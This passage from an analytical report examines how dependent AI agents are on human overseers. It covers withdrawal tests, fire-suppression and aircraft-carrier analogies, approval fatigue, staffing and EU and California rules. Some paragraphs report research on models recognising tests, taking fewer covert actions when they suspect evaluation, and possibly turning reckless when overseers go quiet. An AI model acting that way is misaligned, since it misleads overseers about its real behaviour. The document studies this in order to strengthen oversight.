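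A comparison group helps separate the effect of missing overseers from other weekend changes. Suppose an agent's error rate rises from 2% on weekdays to 3.5% at weekends in a department without weekend overseers, while in a similar department with full staffing all week it rises from 2% to 3%. Only half a percentage point of the 1.5-point rise then looks like an effect of missing overseers. This assumes that weekend work changes the same way in both departments, which the company should check. Public holidays are also useful if an overseer team in one country is off while its agents' customers elsewhere are working normally.

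### When people or models recognise the test

Overseers may be unusually careful when they know a test is coming. Telling staff that tests happen, but not when, is fairer than complete secrecy and still hides which cases are real. The airport replaced at least 10% of its threat images each year, but familiarity with the images may have raised its screeners' scores. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing more of the easy images when average detection approaches 90%.

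AI systems can recognise tests too. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether records of conversations and agents' work came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. These results come from asking models directly, and models may notice tests less often on their own.

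Models that recognise a test do not always change their behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The same paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

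A model that behaves well because it suspects a test will make a regime look less dependent on its overseers than it is. But a model that thinks its actions have no real consequences may be more reckless than usual, which makes the regime look more dependent than it is.

Models are less likely to recognise a test that uses real work. Williams and colleagues found that models identified replayed conversations as tests about as often as they did real traffic, and much less often than they did traditional evaluations. Cutting review of live work reduces the risk of recognition further, because the tasks are real and nobody has to tell the agent that fewer people are checking. The agent may still work this out when its requests go unanswered. Organisers should compare its actions before and after the first unanswered request, and end the test if it starts taking risks it previously avoided.

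## When constant intervention is acceptable, and how to need less of it

Suppose a withdrawal test shows that an AI system would cause serious harm within three days if its overseers stopped work. The company could redesign the system to need less correction, or it could accept the dependence and make sure the overseers never stop. Research on forests favours redesign, while research on hospitals and aircraft carriers gives some support to accepting the dependence.

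### How correction can build up weakness

*Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) describes how agencies get into trouble by suppressing an ecosystem's natural variation. Control works well at first, so the agency drops its research and monitoring and concentrates on controlling more efficiently. Meanwhile, people invest on the assumption that control will continue, and demand more of it when problems appear. By then the ecosystem is less resilient, and a disturbance it would once have absorbed causes a crisis.

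*The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox, 2016) sets out this argument as a series of causal steps, ending in "lock-in", where managers keep treating symptoms because stopping has become too costly. One example comes from James Scott's history of German forestry. Foresters planted a single species of conifer to maximise timber, which left no hollow trees for birds to nest in. They then had to put up nest boxes, reintroduce spiders and raise ant colonies (tended by local schoolchildren), none of which had been necessary in the old forest.

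Fire suppression is the best-studied case. For decades, American policy was to control every wildfire by 10 a.m. the day after its discovery. The US Forest Service still stops about 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, according to the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network's *Fire suppression biases fires to be more extreme*. But putting out a fire leaves wood and brush as fuel, which makes later fires harder to stop.

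Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, describe another effect, which they call suppression bias. Crews easily put out mild fires, so the fires that escape are mostly severe. Hardly any landscape is free of suppression, so the researchers had no real forest for comparison. Instead, they simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions and varied only the suppression.

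Maximum suppression more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity. It raised average severity as much as 102 years of drying from climate change would have. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression. Suppression reduced the total area burned, but as the simulated climate dried, that area doubled every 14 years instead of every 39.

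Suppression bias alone doesn't show that suppression does harm. If crews put out nine mild fires and miss a severe one, the average severity of the remaining fires rises even though no fire has become worse. The buildup of unburned fuel is the more serious problem because it does make later fires worse. Overseers of an AI system can expect a similar bias, since the harms they miss will tend to be the hardest to spot. The equivalent of fuel would be causes of error that nobody removes, along with the extra work and access that a company gives an agent because its record is clean.

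Suppression does better in other simulations. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a study of Mediterranean landscapes, found that strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%, with little difference between climates. Suppression also reduced the area burned by large fires. The damage from suppression therefore seems to depend on the landscape and on how crews fight the fires.

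The U.S. Forest Service (2026) told its staff to use a full suppression strategy on every unplanned fire. Utah supports the policy mainly because of a historic drought, The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports. An article in Resources called a similar plan at the Interior Department a step backward. Both sides could be right, because it is dangerous to stop fighting fires in a forest full of fuel during a drought, even if decades of firefighting put much of the fuel there.

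### How adjustment keeps people safe

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, start from the fact that work usually goes well. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, the conventional approach, which they call Safety-I, studies the one failure and ignores the 9,999 successes. Their alternative, Safety-II, tries to explain the successes. They argue that things go right in a hospital because staff keep adjusting their work to the patients, equipment and colleagues they have that day.

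On this view, an organisation that tries to eliminate adjustment will become less safe. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and Hollnagel and colleagues think a hospital that always followed all of them would stop functioning. They also argue that failures come from the same everyday adjustments as successes, so a manager who knows only about the failures cannot tell which adjustments to discourage.

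Aircraft carriers are the classic example of a system kept safe by constant correction. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent time aboard several US carriers for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Young crews launch and land jets there on a short, moving runway. About half the officers leave each year, and nearly the whole crew changes about every 40 months. Much of the knowledge needed to run the ship is not in any manual.

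To stop a plane landing on an aircraft carrier, the crew must set four engines for the plane's weight and speed. As colleagues read out the settings, as many as a dozen people may be listening, ready to react to anything unexpected. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had handled 250,000 landings, with about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in 20 years.

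Rochlin and colleagues attribute part of this success to the high turnover. Nearly everyone is learning one job while teaching another, which makes the ship "one gigantic school". Citing the organisational theorist Karl Weick, they argue that stable, routine work makes people complacent. Units also normally work below capacity, so if one fails, others can take over its work. Even the lowest-ranking person on deck must halt flights if they see a danger, and won't be punished for a false alarm.

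The carriers' safety still depended on preparation. When the Navy cut one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks.

These studies covered organisations that seemed to succeed and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that flight operations are only one part of a carrier's work and may not represent the rest. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Safety-I is little like what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. If she is right, Safety-II is less of a departure than its supporters think, though adjustment could still matter as much as they say.

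### Where the two views part

The two sides disagree about the lasting effects of an intervention, but both accept intervention and think it is not enough on its own. Cox notes that Holling and Meffe called society's control over nature "undeniably to our individual and collective benefit". Hollnagel and colleagues want to combine Safety-II with existing methods.

Correcting a wrong setting on an aircraft carrier can teach someone, and it doesn't make the next landing harder. Putting out a forest fire, however, leaves more fuel for the next one. Something similar can happen on hospital wards, because nurses who patch a problem without reporting it, as most did in Tucker and Edmondson's study, leave its cause in place. Learning on carriers was imperfect too. The Navy did not document setting errors that someone corrected in time, so its records could not show whether such errors were becoming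 more common.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI system develops n new causes of error a month, and each cause keeps producing errors until someone removes it. Overseers correct every error, and a share f of their corrections also remove the cause. The number of causes stops growing when staff remove them as fast as they appear, so

corrections per month = n ÷ f

Each cause produces one first error, so n of these corrections are for new causes and the rest are repeats. The share of repeats is 1 − f. With ten new causes a month, the long-run results are:

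| Corrections that remove the cause | Corrections a month | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0% |
| 50% | 20 | 50% |
| 10% | 100 | 90% |
| 0% | Keeps rising | Approaches 100% |

If each cause produces two errors a month and nobody removes any of the causes, the overseers will be making 240 corrections a month after a year. The record will show no harm as long as they can keep up with the corrections.

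A company can therefore learn a lot from the share of its corrections that are repeats, meaning they have the same cause as an earlier one. A team that defines causes narrowly will find few repeats, so two people should classify a sample independently. A new version of the agent may also remove old causes by accident, which would make the overseers look better at learning than they are.

Repeated withdrawal tests can check whether corrections are removing the causes of problems. If they are, problems should grow more slowly in each new test of the same kind of work. If problems grow at the same rate or faster, the corrections are probably only keeping the results presentable.

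### Conditions for acceptable dependence

Even a regime that learns will need some correction. The added risk from interruptions in oversight is roughly

extra harm per year = lapses per year × length of each lapse × rate of dangerous events

Regime B's system produces 100 dangerous events a month. If its overseers are absent four times a year for eight hours each time, the absences cause about 4.4 harms a year. If the system instead stops after five minutes without an overseer, the same absences cause about one harm every 22 years, not counting any harm from stopping.

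The formula suggests five conditions for accepting active dependence:

- The company declares the dependence to everyone who relies on the system, so that nobody cuts the staff or expands the system without knowing the risk.
- It measures the intervention load, the catch rate and the share of repeats, since it can't otherwise estimate the rate of dangerous events.
- It keeps enough staff in reserve to cover illness, resignations and surges in demand, which makes lapses rarer.
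- It tests the regime with planted errors and planned absences, because an untested reserve may not work.
- The system goes to a safe default when oversight lapses, which limits how long the danger lasts.

A company can't fully make up for failing one condition by doing well on another. Extra staff make lapses rarer but not shorter, and a safe default doesn't help if the overseers are present but no longer paying attention. Aircraft carriers meet most of the conditions but fall short on measurement. Halting flights is also only a partial safe default, because planes already in the air still have to land.

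Meeting all five conditions doesn't make dependence acceptable if a single missed action could be catastrophic. Reserve staff can't guarantee catching every such action, so the company would need to remove the agent's ability to take it.

### Safe defaults

Stopping, the obvious default, can itself create a hazard, as the San Francisco blackout showed. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move by hand. Dozens of cars stopped at busy junctions can hold up ambulances, even though a single one on a quiet street is only a nuisance. Developers therefore need to test a default with many systems using it at once.

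A better default for a car is to leave the traffic and park, but it must be able to do this without help in the same conditions that made it ask for help. Similarly, a coding agent should finish or undo a database change before it stops, since a half-finished change may be worse than a complete one or none at all.

Waiting makes sense when it costs less than the risk it avoids:

cost of waiting < chance of danger × damage

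Suppose a dangerous command would destroy 1,000 hours of work, and each hour spent waiting for a reviewer loses one hour of work. For a kind of command that is dangerous one time in 10,000, it is worth waiting at most six minutes, compared with ten hours for a kind that is dangerous one time in 100. A single default for all commands would therefore either waste time on the safer ones or take too much risk with the more dangerous ones. The calculation should also include harm to other people, such as the patient in a delayed ambulance.

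Some work has no safe default. Hollnagel and colleagues note that airlines can cancel flights in bad weather, and that European airspace closed when an Icelandic volcano erupted in 2010, but doctors often can't postpone treatment. If a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to see first, its fallback has to be staff who can do the job without AI. Keeping those staff available and their skills current costs money, and may cancel much of the saving from the AI.

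People also need the means to recover. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the ability to pause an agent, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state. It recommends judging oversight partly by how well recovery works, since an approval button alone doesn't show that.

### A ceiling on repair work

Google's 50% ceiling on toil gives its engineers time to remove causes. The correction model shows why this could save time overall. Suppose each correction takes an hour, removing a cause takes ten, and ten new causes appear each month. A team that removes the cause after 10% of corrections spends 100 hours a month on corrections and 100 on removal. A team that does so after 50% of corrections spends 20 hours on corrections and the same 100 on removal. In the long run, both teams remove ten causes a month, but the first team leaves each one in place for longer.

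The slower team would only just stay within a 50% ceiling on time spent on routine corrections. If it removed the cause after 5% of corrections, routine corrections would take up two-thirds of its time, and it would have to stop accepting new work until it caught up.

The ceiling has drawbacks. Clearing a backlog of old causes takes time at first, while overseers still have to correct errors. Some of the work of removing causes is wasted if a new version of the agent would have eliminated them anyway. Staff near the ceiling may also record routine corrections as engineering work or leave them out of the log.

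### Fewer and weightier approvals

Asking people to approve more actions can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its user for approval five times with one that asks 300 times. The second system submits more actions for review, but by the three-hundredth request the user is likely to approve a malicious action.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of when asking less often is safer. Its testers' refusal rate was 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. If those rates apply to a long session, asking about only a few commands stops more dangerous ones than asking about every command, as long as those few include at least 30% of the dangerous ones. The remaining dangerous commands would run without human review, so the company would need a monitor or a sandbox to contain them.

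It is therefore essential to choose the right actions for human decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends basing that choice on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Kreider and colleagues' fire simulations offer a loose parallel. When crews concentrated on intense fires and let more of the mild ones burn, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was 15% to 17% lower than with no suppression. Letting an agent make small, reversible mistakes could likewise show developers which causes of those mistakes to remove.

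The Singapore document also proposes relaxing approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated its reliability. This is sensible only if the evidence comes from tests that separate the agent's performance from its overseers' work. Otherwise, a company could remove its reviewers because of a good record that depended on their work.

Reviewers who have fewer decisions to make may still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on several tasks. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. An approval request should therefore specify the evidence a reviewer needs, such as the result of restoring a backup before a deletion. Preparing that evidence takes longer, so this is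 practical only if requests are rare.

### Rotation and practice

Rotation spreads knowledge among more people and makes the work less monotonous. The carriers show that an organisation can rotate nearly everyone and remain safe, but Rochlin and colleagues also saw new arrivals cause confusion, and improvements sometimes disappear when the person who had made them left. The Navy could tolerate this because long-serving petty officers moved between similar ships and trained each new crew. An AI company that rotated its reviewers without keeping such experts might end up with a team in which nobody knew the work well.

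The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, recommends that employers formally require regular practice without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using the planted errors a reviewer misses to decide when that reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining.

Practice takes staff time. If a team is busy 85% of the time and sets aside a tenth of its hours for practice, it will be busy for 94% of the hours that remain, which leaves little room for a surge in work. The company would have to hire more people or run fewer systems, and it will probably cut practice first when work piles up.

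### Growing only as fast as oversight allows

A company can add AI systems much faster than it can train people to oversee them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, based on the risk of the work. If the load exceeds that limit, the company must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also proposes tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch, so that a team can't stay within its limit by skimming.

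The limit should reflect demand during a surge. The illustrative team of 70 can clear 140 requests a minute. Its 3,000 cars normally make 100 a minute, but they made 180 in the blackout example. To keep utilisation at 90% or less in such a surge, the company would have to run at most 2,100 cars or employ 100 staff. If surge requests also took 40 seconds instead of 30, it would need 134 staff for 3,000 cars.

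Most of these people would have little to do on an ordinary day, so their jobs would be an obvious target for cuts. They could use quiet periods to practise or to remove causes of error, as long as they could return to the queue at once. A company could also reduce the surge by redesigning its cars, as Waymo has tried to do, but it should add cars only after a test confirms that the surge has shrunk.

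### What the law requires

None of the main rules that bear on these questions requires proof in advance that oversight works when staff are overloaded or absent.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general standard for human oversight. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and override or reverse them. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. These requirements cover what overseers can do, but they don't set a minimum catch rate or require a trial with half the overseers away.

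The duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed standards, and regulators will presume that companies following them comply with the Act (Data Protection Report, 2026). The committee could still include tests of oversight under load, which would matter more in practice than the general wording of Article 14.

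Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. According to the World Economic Forum article, a token human review doesn't exempt a decision from this rule, because the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to assess it. A bank whose overloaded staff approve every automated loan refusal could therefore be breaking the law.

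The GDPR also implies a kind of safe default, since the bank can't lawfully issue the refusal when no qualified reviewer is available, unless an exception applies. But the rule concerns individual decisions. It doesn't require the bank to measure how many bad refusals its reviewers catch, or to show in advance that they can handle a busy week.

California collects figures that come closer to measuring dependence. Driverless-car companies must report "stoppage events" to the state's Public Utilities Commission every quarter. These are the long stops that Waymo counted during the blackout. A shortage of remote staff should increase the count, as it probably did then.

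However, the count is a poor measure of dependence while staffing is adequate. A car that needs help ten times a day and gets each answer within 30 seconds would add no stoppages to the count, while a car that needs help once and waits three minutes would add one.

Outsiders can't see most of this information either. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its count for the blackout but still claims confidentiality for its quarterly figures. It also told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking should address.

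California sets one response-time standard, the 30-second limit for emergency hotlines. The commission could add a similar standard for requests from the cars, and require companies to report the number of requests and the reply times in their busiest hour. It could also have them simulate a citywide blackout each year with a normal shift of remote staff, then repeat the exercise with nobody answering. The drill would take staff away from live work for a few hours. Companies might also prepare for it unusually well, so the commission should choose the date and announce it late.
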